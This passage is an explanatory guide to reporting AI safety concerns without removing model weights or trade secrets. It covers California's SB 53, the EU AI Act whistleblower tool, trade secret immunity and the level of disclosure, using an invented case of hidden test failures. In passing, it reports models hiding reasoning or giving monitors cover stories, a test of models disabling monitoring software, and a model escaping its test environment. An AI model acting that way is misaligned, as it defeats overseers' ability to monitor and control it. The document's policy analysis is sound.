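# Reporting AI safety concerns without removing model weights or company secrets

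## Why do safety reports and the protection of AI secrets conflict?

A whistleblower at an AI company is an employee, contractor or former worker who reports a danger or wrongdoing to someone inside or outside the company. Outsiders depend on whistleblowers because AI companies test their strongest models in private and publish only part of what they find. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a legal study, argues that whistleblowing works well where one side holds most of the information, as in corporate fraud, and that trade secrecy and the opacity of AI systems create the same imbalance.

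The same companies hold files that rivals and foreign states would like to steal. Proof of a safety failure is often in the same folders as those files, or inside them. An employee who takes the proof out of the company can do harm of its own, but a report without it may convince nobody.

### Model weights and algorithmic secrets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND, a US research organisation, described them in a 2024 report as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. They are stored in very large but ordinary computer files. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and without the limits the company puts on its public service.

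Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, code and settings that would help a rival or a state build a similar model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied these secrets with the help of 20 experts. Some secrets take tens of thousands of lines of code to write down, while others are tuning tricks that a person can explain in a few sentences. The researchers found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how hard it is to steal. Their example is the attention mechanism behind today's language models, which is simple enough that someone could learn it by overhearing a phone call.

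Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately. A stolen method brings no immediate benefit and is of little use without computing power, data and engineers, but a thief who has these can apply it to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. This is roughly a threefold gain each year, and a rival who steals the methods gets some of it without doing the research.

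Some insiders do steal AI secrets. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade secret theft for taking hundreds of confidential documents on AI chip technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported in September that Ding's sentence was one day short of a year. In October US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a hidden audio recorder. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that OpenAI staff found the device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room that the engineer had no authority to enter. In testimony to the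 US Senate that April, Toner (2026) had listed insiders among the ways Chinese companies could obtain American models and algorithmic secrets.

A security team that sees someone copying internal files cannot tell from the copying alone whether that person is a spy or a whistleblower. Lawmakers face a similar problem. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, warns in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a competitor's weights by hiring someone who had access to them. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it.

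Safety reports sometimes help protect AI secrets. An employee who reports that model weights sit on a badly guarded server is protecting them, and *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower reports among the ways a government could check that companies follow security rules. The two aims conflict when the danger is in the model itself.

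### How the evidence gets mixed with the secrets

Later sections return to this invented case. A company publishes a safety report saying that its new model passed a loss-of-control test, which examines whether a model will evade human oversight, for instance by switching off the software that monitors it. An engineer opens the internal logs and finds that the company ran the test 50 times and the model failed 14 times, or 28%. Somebody dropped the failures, so the published result is based on the other 36 runs. The proof is in the logs and in one checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from the time of the test. Six people, including the engineer, can open the log folder.

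A log of this kind records the task, what the model wrote, the commands it ran and whether it passed. It usually also records the settings, the checkpoint's name and location, and parts of the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count harnesses among the know-how worth protecting, and note that configurations can also contain such know-how. So a page that shows the model failing may also show a rival how the company gets better performance from its models. Disclosing the checkpoint itself would be worse, because it is a full set of weights, and weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

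Engineers keep whatever they need to repeat a run in one place so that they can find their own mistakes. As a result, evidence for a safety report can end up among company secrets without anyone having hidden it there.

### Four jobs for evidence

A report may have to serve four purposes, and each calls for different material, so the whistleblower's choice is not between taking all the evidence and taking none.

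Raising the alarm requires the least disclosure. The engineer could write in one sentence that the company published a report that the model passed, but its own records show 14 failures in 50 runs. That sentence contains no code, settings or weights.

Getting people to believe a report is harder. In November 2026 more than two dozen unnamed sources told the news site Axios that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) also reported their account of models that hid their reasoning or gave monitors a cover story. The sources succeeded in raising the alarm, and their number adds some credibility, but their claims about internal tests came without a named test, a date or a record that an outsider could ask to see. This let the companies reply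 in general terms. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements, and Anthropic's said the company might slow down or hold models back. The invented engineer can do better without copying anything, by giving the name of the test, its date, the number of runs and a pointer, meaning a description of where the logs are. Those details are easy to check for anyone who can get the company to show them the logs, and hard for an outsider to make up.

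An investigation needs the original records, complete and unaltered, because the company may have an innocent explanation. Perhaps a software fault spoiled 14 runs and the staff were right to discard them. The full logs would probably show whether that happened. If they did not, investigators could have the test rerun on the checkpoint under the same settings. A model that fails 28% of the time would get through ten runs without a failure only about 4% of the time (0.72^10), and through twenty only about 0.1% of the time. Rerunning the test is the only step for which the weights are useful, and the company can do it on its own machines while investigators watch. The investigators therefore do not need a copy of the weights, from the whistleblower or anyone else.

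Defending a whistleblower against retaliation depends on evidence, such as dated messages and performance reviews, of what the whistleblower reported, to whom and when, whether the managers knew, and what they did next. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how hard this can be even for a senior person. OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of the executive's objections to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, the executive denies it, and almost nobody can prove which account is true. A model checkpoint would not help resolve that dispute. The contents of a log might have some minor relevance, since protection under some whistleblower laws depends on whether the person reasonably believed there was a danger, but an accurate note of what the log showed may be enough for that.

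People under pressure do not sort their evidence this way. An employee who expects to be disbelieved and dismissed has a motive to copy everything. Another will say nothing for fear of breaching a confidentiality agreement. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that staff may have this fear even when they talk to outside reviewers examining the company's compliance.

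### Six people, six suspects

Anonymity can protect people well in a large organisation that shares information widely, but it is weak when few people know the reported fact. If six people could open the log folder, an anonymous report about its contents leaves six suspects. An investigator who can halve the group with each clue needs at most three clues to narrow it to one person, and the report may supply them through a turn of phrase, a detail that only the night shift saw, or the date it arrived. An employer determined to retaliate can also move all six to other work without knowing who made the report.

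In 2017, a news outlet obtained a top secret US intelligence report and, while preparing a story, gave a copy to the agency that wrote it. *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (Garrick, 2017) describes how the source was traced. The agency saw creases in the pages, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out by hand. An audit showed that six people had printed it, and a check of their desk computers found that one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had exchanged emails with the outlet. The FBI was at Winner's home four days after the outlet first contacted the agency, and Winner, according to the affidavit, admitted sending the document. If the outlet had described the contents in general terms and kept the pages to itself, the agency would have had no creases to examine, though an audit of who had opened or printed the report might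 still have produced a short list.

Better security makes this problem worse. For Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the central defence for algorithmic secrets is compartmentalisation, which means splitting up information so that few people hold all of it. OpenAI adopted a form of it called "information tenting". The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that only staff with clearance for the model later released as o1 could discuss it with the people building it. After the recorder case, researchers quoted in DiMolfetta and Croxton's *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (2026) called for tighter limits on what employees can access. Such limits are sensible against spies, but they also mean that fewer people could notice a dropped test result and that there are fewer suspects when one of them reports it.

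A whistleblower who stays anonymous to the employer will also struggle to show later that a dismissal was punishment for reporting, because the employer can say it did not know who made the report.

### The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter

Demands for a channel for such reports became prominent in June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. OpenAI had recently been pressing departing staff to agree never to criticise the company, under threat of losing their vested shares. The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because those laws focus on illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared involved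 no illegal act.

The signatories asked companies for four commitments. Companies would not use contracts or threats to employees' shares to stop criticism about risk. They would set up a "verifiably anonymous" process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would let staff raise concerns openly, including in public, as long as trade secrets were appropriately protected. And they would not punish people who made confidential information public after other processes had failed. In return, the signatories accepted that a report should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should try the anonymous process first once an adequate one existed.

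The letter's condition about trade secrets applies to open criticism and does not appear in its request for an anonymous process. Saunders, a signatory, explains the thinking in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, which separates trade secrets, which would help another organisation replicate a system, from the much larger body of confidential information, which is anything the company has not made public. By these definitions, the figure of 14 failures in 50 runs is confidential but not a trade secret, while the harness code in the same log is both. Saunders would let confidential material go through the closed process to an independent body with a duty to protect it, and keep trade secrets out of what staff say openly. The letter left open how such a body would store what it received, or how it would check a claim whose proof was still on the company's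 servers.

### Three criteria for judging a channel

The first criterion is protection of the whistleblower. It covers whether the channel hides the person's identity, from whom, and what help remains if the employer works it out. If the employer has only six suspects, that help may matter more than anonymity.

The next criterion is the risk of a leak, which can happen at three points. Material can leak in transit, from a personal laptop or email account. It can leak from the person or body that receives the report, through a break-in or a careless member of staff. The recipient can also pass it to somebody else, as the news outlet did in the Winner case. A leak can expose a company secret or the whistleblower's name, and in that case one document exposed both.

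The last criterion is whether the recipient can verify the report and act on it. To verify it, the recipient needs people who can read a test log and some way to get the company to produce one. Acting on it requires the power to demand records, correct a published claim or delay a release. A journalist, for example, can publish but cannot order the company to hand over its logs.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes the hopeful view that a clear reporting process can serve accountability while limiting exposure of trade secrets. It can, but a channel may do very well on one criterion and fail the other two. Saunders gives the example of a company hotline that reaches a single board member, who can tell which employee is calling and may prefer to keep an embarrassing matter quiet. Such a hotline leaks almost nothing, but the engineer with the 14 failed runs would still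 be unwise to call it.

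## What reporting channels do AI company staff have now?

Most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California. If the engineer with the 14 dropped failures worked there, until 2026 they would have relied mainly on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which protects employees who report a violation of law to a government agency or to someone in authority at the company. It does not protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law, which was the complaint in the 2024 letter.

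California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, fills part of this gap. It protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, whether or not the company has broken a law. It also turns several safety promises into legal duties, so an employee who reports a broken promise may now be reporting a violation of the law.

### Who can use SB 53

The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places further duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

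These companies are hard to identify. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists only two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, xAI and OpenAI, and classes only OpenAI as large. Three days later, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies by Kodama and Chen (2026), also named Google and Anthropic among the developers that California and EU rules govern. Anthropic had already published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025. The threshold depends on computing power, which companies rarely disclose, so employees may not know whether their employer meets it. One clue is that every frontier developer must give its covered employees a clear notice of their rights, either on display at work or in writing once a year.

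A "covered employee" is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of model weights that causes injury or loss, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only part of the safety team. Courts may have to decide which reading applies. The hypothetical engineer, who checks the results of loss-of-control tests, would probably be covered, but contractors doing the same work and staff at outside evaluators probably would not, although AI companies often use contractors to test their models.

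### What they may report

A covered employee may report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 sets a high bar for that risk. The model must be likely enough to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

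- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A covered employee may also report that the developer has broken the same act's transparency rules, one of which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. This is the better ground for the engineer, whose company left the 14 failures out of its safety report. The engineer needs reasonable cause to believe that the report was misleading, but does not have to estimate how many people the model might kill. Colleagues who are not covered employees could report the same violation under section 1102.5. The company would still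 have a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, for example because a software fault really had spoiled the 14 runs.

Suppose the company had honestly published the 28% failure rate and released the model anyway. It would have said nothing false, so the engineer would have to argue that the release posed a catastrophic risk. A test failure rate does not show how many people would die, or whether they would die in a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI worries that this uncertainty will deter people from reporting, and notes that a risk of 49 deaths appears not to meet the definition of catastrophic risk. It also finds that the definition excludes a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however large the damage.

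### Where an SB 53 report can go

SB 53 protects reports to the state Attorney General, a "federal authority", a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The Attorney General also runs a whistleblower hotline. The act does not expressly protect disclosure to the press or the public, even in an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI is unsure whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

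Large frontier developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company has to update the whistleblower every month on its investigation and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. This is an improvement on the hotline Saunders described, which depended on a single board member.

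The internal process does less to protect anonymity. SB 53 does not forbid companies from trying to identify a whistleblower, and the Institute for Law & AI expects that they will often succeed, especially if they open the channel only to covered employees. The engineer already had little anonymity, as one of six people with access to the logs. The act requires the process to be "reasonable" but doesn't define the word, so a company could assign it to in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company. An employee may use the process on a good-faith belief, but protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a stricter test. Someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliates.

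An employee who sues has some advantages. Once they show that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can order temporary relief while the case continues and can award legal fees. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

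The response to a report depends on the ground the employee used. If a large developer made a misleading statement, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If a danger breaks no law, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene and no federal body has established jurisdiction, according to the Institute for Law & AI. So the engineer's original case is much easier to act on than the version in which the company told the truth and released the model.

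### The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool

The European Commission has a reporting channel specifically for the AI industry, the AI Act Whistleblower Tool. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, launched it in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider may use it. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. The Commission's guidance, quoted in *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (Creatives Unite, 2025), adds former employees and self-employed collaborators. So a contractor whom SB 53 does not cover can use the EU tool.

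The whistleblower writes a report in any official EU language, attaches supporting documents and receives access to a secure inbox. The AI Office can send questions to the inbox, and the whistleblower can answer without giving a name. This is useful when a report points to evidence instead of including it. For example, if a report says that the company dropped 14 runs, an official can ask which test they came from and where the logs are, which a one-way tip line wouldn't allow. Each answer may also help the company identify the whistleblower if the company ever sees it.

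The Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and to report on follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), adds that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, advised the Office on the channel but acknowledges that it cannot verify these protections in practice.

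For the tool's first eight months, confidentiality was the main safeguard. The Commission warned users that they had no legal protection if an employer retaliated against them for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. That changed on 2 August 2026, the date the Commission had given for protection to begin under Article 87 of the AI Act. The article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act. The Directive bans retaliation against people who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. According to the guide at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Directive covers contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees, and it protects disclosure to the public in some urgent cases. It overrides a confidentiality agreement only for information that the person reasonably thought necessary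 to reveal the breach.

A directive works through each member state's national law, so whistleblowers in Dublin and Paris will bring claims under different statutes. Enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began on the same day in August. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission lists the tool among the Office's sources of information and promises to treat reports confidentially, but does not mention the Directive.

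People outside the EU may use the tool too, but whether the ban on retaliation covers them depends on the law governing their employment contract. An engineer employed under Californian law could report confidentially through the tool but would not have the EU's protection against retaliation. AIWI suggests that some Americans could gain protection through a separate US Securities and Exchange Commission procedure if their information shows that the company misled shareholders.

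### Trade secrets and the 2016 immunity

A ban on retaliation does not by itself stop a company from suing over a trade secret. Under US law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that the company takes reasonable steps to protect. The harness code in the engineer's log would almost certainly qualify. Anyone who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can face a lawsuit or a criminal charge.

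Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given whistleblowers immunity from civil and criminal liability for disclosing trade secrets, but only if the disclosure meets all the conditions that LawAI quotes from the statute.

The whistleblower must disclose the secret "in confidence", which includes a private submission to an investigator but not a post on social media.

The American trade secret immunity requires the recipient to be a federal, state or local government official, or an attorney. A whistleblower can disclose to an official directly or indirectly, such as through a lawyer. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators or, on a plain reading, to European Commission officials. A Californian employee who uploaded a log containing harness code to the EU tool would be sending a trade secret to a recipient that the immunity does not mention.

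Finally, the disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". A suspicion is enough, even if it turns out to be wrong. The word "solely" is meant to exclude people who also have another purpose, such as an employee who wants to impress a rival company.

This last condition is why a lawful but dangerous act falls outside the immunity. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its tests show that users can get the model to give effective help with biological weapons. If no law forbids the release, an employee who reports it has no suspected violation to cite, even if the danger is serious and the official would keep the report confidential. Sayidali and colleagues describe a real incident that raises a similar difficulty. An OpenAI model being tested for its hacking ability broke out of its test environment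 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body.

SB 53 may therefore protect some reports that the federal immunity does not clearly cover. In the case of the misleading safety report, the engineer suspects a violation of SB 53, so a confidential report to the Attorney General should satisfy every condition of the immunity. In the case of the honest safety report and the dangerous release, SB 53 may protect the engineer's job, but the immunity does not clearly cover trade secrets in the engineer's report. A court might refuse to punish the disclosure, but the engineer would have to take that chance or leave the trade secrets out. A report that gave only the number of failures and said where to find the logs would not need the immunity, at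 least under Saunders's definition of a trade secret.

The conditions also cover only disclosure, so an employee should not assume that they excuse copying files to a personal laptop beforehand.

### New York and the bills in Congress

New York has its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, but the state's general whistleblower statute matters more to staff who want to report a danger. The Institute for Law & AI compares it favourably with California's. New York's statute protects contractors as well as employees, doesn't require a violation of law, and covers a risk of significant harm to even one person. An engineer in New York could therefore report a dangerous release, even if the company had described it honestly, without showing that it might kill 50 people.

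The most developed federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) sets out its main terms. The Act would protect reports that a company has failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign state or another thief steal model weights or algorithmic secrets. Employers could not use a contract to make staff give up these rights.

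The bill handles confidential material in reports of danger by limiting who may receive it. It would protect a report to an appropriate government official or someone inside the company, but not one to the media or a watchdog group. Bullock and Arnold consider this a sensible way to stop a disgruntled employee from giving technical secrets to a competitor. The bill would not limit how much material the employee gives the official.

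In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as one it must pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but *Whistleblowing in Focus*, a memorandum by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes the 2025 bill as already covering independent contractors. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions, which Sayidali and colleagues praise only "to an extent". All three were still proposals in August 2026.

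Sayidali and colleagues also welcome these proposals' ban on arbitration clauses that staff sign before any dispute begins. Such clauses move disputes from open court to a private hearing. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Meta used one to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting a book critical of the company.

### What companies tell staff about confidential material

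Drew reports in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. Despite this concern, the companies' published policies are not precise about how an employee should handle sensitive evidence.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates OpenAI's January 2026 policy as the most comprehensive among frontier companies. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff are always free to report to an outside authority, including Congress and the California Attorney General, without telling the company first. Misconduct under the policy includes exfiltration of internal information, unauthorised disclosure to third parties, and "taking OpenAI's documents outside of our IT system, unless protected by law".

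OpenAI does not explain what "unless protected by law" covers, so an employee who wants to attach a test log to a report for the Attorney General has to work out whether SB 53, section 1102.5 or the federal immunity protects the attachment as well as the report. If the employee gets this wrong, the company could dismiss them for theft. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by telling staff that they may give an authority the name and location of a file.

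OpenAI's internal route avoids that problem because the evidence never leaves the company. Staff can report anonymously in writing through its Integrity Line, and the company says it cannot use metadata to identify them. Its compliance team sorts the reports. If a report concerns misconduct, an investigator gathers documents and interviews people. If it concerns an "AI Safety Concern", OpenAI reviews whether the right people made the decision with enough information, which it says is not a formal investigation. The engineer's report could fit either category, because OpenAI lists breaches of its safety framework as AI safety concerns and violations of safety law as misconduct. The engineer would do well to state plainly that the published result may break the law, since an investigator who gathers documents is more likely to open the logs.

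Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services, a general forum for safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promises confidentiality to people who report, but the Hub gives no guidance on company files. The Hub also identifies a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, as the one for complying with SB 53. That law requires a large developer's anonymous process to accept reports of breaches of its framework, among other violations, but the description of Anthropic's anonymous channel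 does not mention them.

The other companies disclose less about their policies. Google said in the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. Meta's code of conduct refers to its whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). AIWI's *AI Companies* lists Google, Meta and xAI as disclosing only that a policy exists. Outsiders cannot check whether these companies give staff clear instructions on confidential evidence.

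Staff may not know the instructions either. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier companies and found that a large share did not know or understand their employer's system. One former insider said managers automatically learned when someone took the internal whistleblowing training. An employee in that position cannot safely ask how to handle a sensitive file before deciding whether to report.

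### Instructions for handling the evidence

SB 53's rules on sensitive material apply only to the officials who hold a whistleblower's report and not to the employee who writes it. The Attorney General may pass a report to other state bodies, the Legislature or the federal government, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before doing so. California's public records law does not apply to these reports, so a rival cannot obtain them by request. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the external channels still have no specific duty to keep the whistleblower anonymous or the report confidential.

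| Channel or rule | Permitted recipients | Guidance to the whistleblower on sensitive material |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | None |
| EU whistleblower tool | EU AI Office | The whistleblower may attach documents; the Commission's description sets no limit on their contents |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | US officials and attorneys | Disclose in confidence, and only to report or investigate a suspected violation |
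| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | US officials, people inside the company | Limits on the recipient, for reports of danger |
| OpenAI's policy | Internal channels, any outside authority | Do not take documents out of company systems "unless protected by law" |
| Anthropic's Transparency Hub | Three internal channels | None |

Only the Defend Trade Secrets Act and OpenAI's policy directly address how an employee handles secret material, and both set a test that someone else may apply after the employee has acted. Neither gives steps for the day the engineer finds the log, such as leaving the checkpoint on the server and writing down its name, the date and the number of runs. The EU tool comes closest to a working procedure because officials can use its inbox to ask for more information, but a frightened employee could still upload the whole log folder on the first day. A lawyer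 is the safest first recipient for an American whistleblower reporting a suspected violation. The federal immunity covers a confidential disclosure to a lawyer for that purpose, and the lawyer can help decide what the Attorney General needs to see.

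## How little can a report contain and still be acted on?

The engineer with the 14 dropped failures now knows where to send a report but not what to put in it. One approach is minimum-necessary disclosure, which means giving the recipient only the information needed for the next step. An official usually decides first whether to look into a report, which takes far less material than proving a violation in court. The engineer can therefore include little at first and add more as the official asks for it.

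Laws in other fields differ on whether such a limit binds whistleblowers. American health-privacy law imposes one on hospitals but exempts staff who report them, while EU law applies a looser limit to whistleblowers.

### The health-privacy rule and its exception

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, a health-insurance law. The rule requires "covered entities", mainly health-care providers and insurers, to make reasonable efforts to limit the patient information they use, disclose or request to the minimum necessary for the purpose (HHS, 2017).

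Before releasing any information, the organisation decides how much is necessary. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* tells hospitals to set standard protocols for routine disclosures and to review unusual ones individually. A hospital whose staff need entire medical records must say so in its policies and justify it. When a public official states that a request covers only the minimum necessary, the hospital may rely on that statement if that is reasonable, but it can still decide for itself.

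A separate exception covers a nurse who reports the hospital. The nurse must believe in good faith that the hospital is acting unlawfully, breaching professional standards or endangering people. The disclosure must go to a health oversight agency, a public health authority, an accreditation body or the nurse's own lawyer. Some commenters on the draft rule wanted the minimum-necessary standard to apply to whistleblowers too. According to the commentary reprinted in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, HHS refused because HIPAA gave it authority over covered entities but not their workers, and because it did not want to create a new barrier to whistleblowing.

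The Privacy Rule exception limits who may receive patient records but not how many the nurse may send. Under the exception, the hospital has not broken the rule when the nurse sends records to an inspector, and it cannot use the rule as a reason to punish the nurse. But HHS left open what the hospital could do to the nurse under other laws.

### The EU's necessity test

The Whistleblower Directive (European Union, 2019) requires more of the individual. Whistleblowers escape liability for disclosing information if they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The preamble says this protection does not cover "superfluous information" they disclosed without such grounds.

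Under this test, the whistleblower first decides what is necessary to disclose, usually alone, and a court may review the decision later. The court considers what the person reasonably believed, so someone who sends a page that turns out to be unnecessary can still be protected. If the engineer worked in Dublin, reporting 14 failures in 50 runs would easily pass the test, and the log pages that show the failures probably would too. The checkpoint would be much harder to defend, because the logs are enough to reveal the breach.

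The Directive allows more latitude in how the whistleblower obtained the material. The preamble covers employees who copy documents they can lawfully open, or take them off the premises, even if their contract says the documents belong to the company. National criminal law still governs hacking and trespass. Under European Union law, an authority that receives a trade secret may use or disclose it only as far as proper follow-up requires.

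The American exception leaves how much to disclose to the whistleblower's conscience. The European test sets a limit, but a whistleblower may not learn where that limit is until a court rules. Employees take a risk when someone else judges their disclosures later. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 over information they had allegedly shared with outside evaluators, an accusation they dispute.

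An AI reporting office could reduce this risk by borrowing from the hospital rule. The official would state in writing what the office needs for its next step, and the whistleblower would send only that. The inbox in the EU whistleblower tool already allows this exchange. The authority's written request would probably be the best evidence of reasonable grounds.

### Four levels of disclosure

A whistleblower can move through four levels of disclosure, stopping at the lowest one that lets the recipient take the next step.

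| Level | What the whistleblower sends | What the recipient can do | What would justify going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain statement | The concern, in a sentence or two | Compare it with other reports and ask questions | The recipient wants to act but does not know which records to request |
| 2. Pointer | The concern, plus the name, date and location of the evidence | Demand particular records and tell the company to keep them | The recipient cannot obtain the records, or cannot judge the danger from a description |
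| 3. Redacted excerpt or summary | A page with the secrets removed, or figures compiled from the records | Have an expert assess the danger and challenge a denial | The dispute turns on the missing details and the company will not produce the original |
| 4. Full file | The complete record | Test innocent explanations and look for alterations | There is no higher level |

A simple count such as 14 failures in 50 runs can appear at any level, because it is the substance of the complaint. In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Saunders, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) doubt that such a figure is a trade secret. They say a safety process might qualify if it gives the company a competitive advantage, but its findings may not.

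Saying which records to look for adds little to a report and helps the recipient a lot. HHS explained in its commentary on the whistleblower exception that an agency issuing a subpoena, a legal demand for records, must explain why the specific records are relevant, or a court will throw the subpoena out. Demanding a mass of records in the hope of finding a few bad ones is expensive and probably unenforceable. An official who knows only that an AI company misreported a safety test might have to ask for every test it ran that year, but with a name and a date, the official can ask for one set of logs.

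The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers whose information leads to large penalties, and it can increase an award for help such as identifying documents. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and documents, and helped staff prepare subpoenas. The SEC said this saved its staff significant time.

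An excerpt or summary makes sense when a description is not enough. For example, if the official cannot tell whether 14 failures are alarming, the engineer could compile a table showing, for each of the 50 runs, whether the model tried to switch off its monitoring software and whether the company counted the run. An expert could learn a lot from that table without seeing any harness code.

Investigators will eventually need the full logs, but they should get them from the company if they can. A whistleblower's copy is a second place the secrets can leak from, and people may dispute whether it was edited. The whistleblower should send the full logs only if the recipient can store them securely and has no other way to get them. Even then, the whistleblower should not take the model checkpoint.

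An early report that points to the relevant logs lets an official tell the company to preserve them. This is a better way to guard against the company deleting evidence than going straight to the full file, as many people will be tempted to do.

### The engineer's report as a pointer

Here is how the engineer might write to the California Attorney General, with invented dates:

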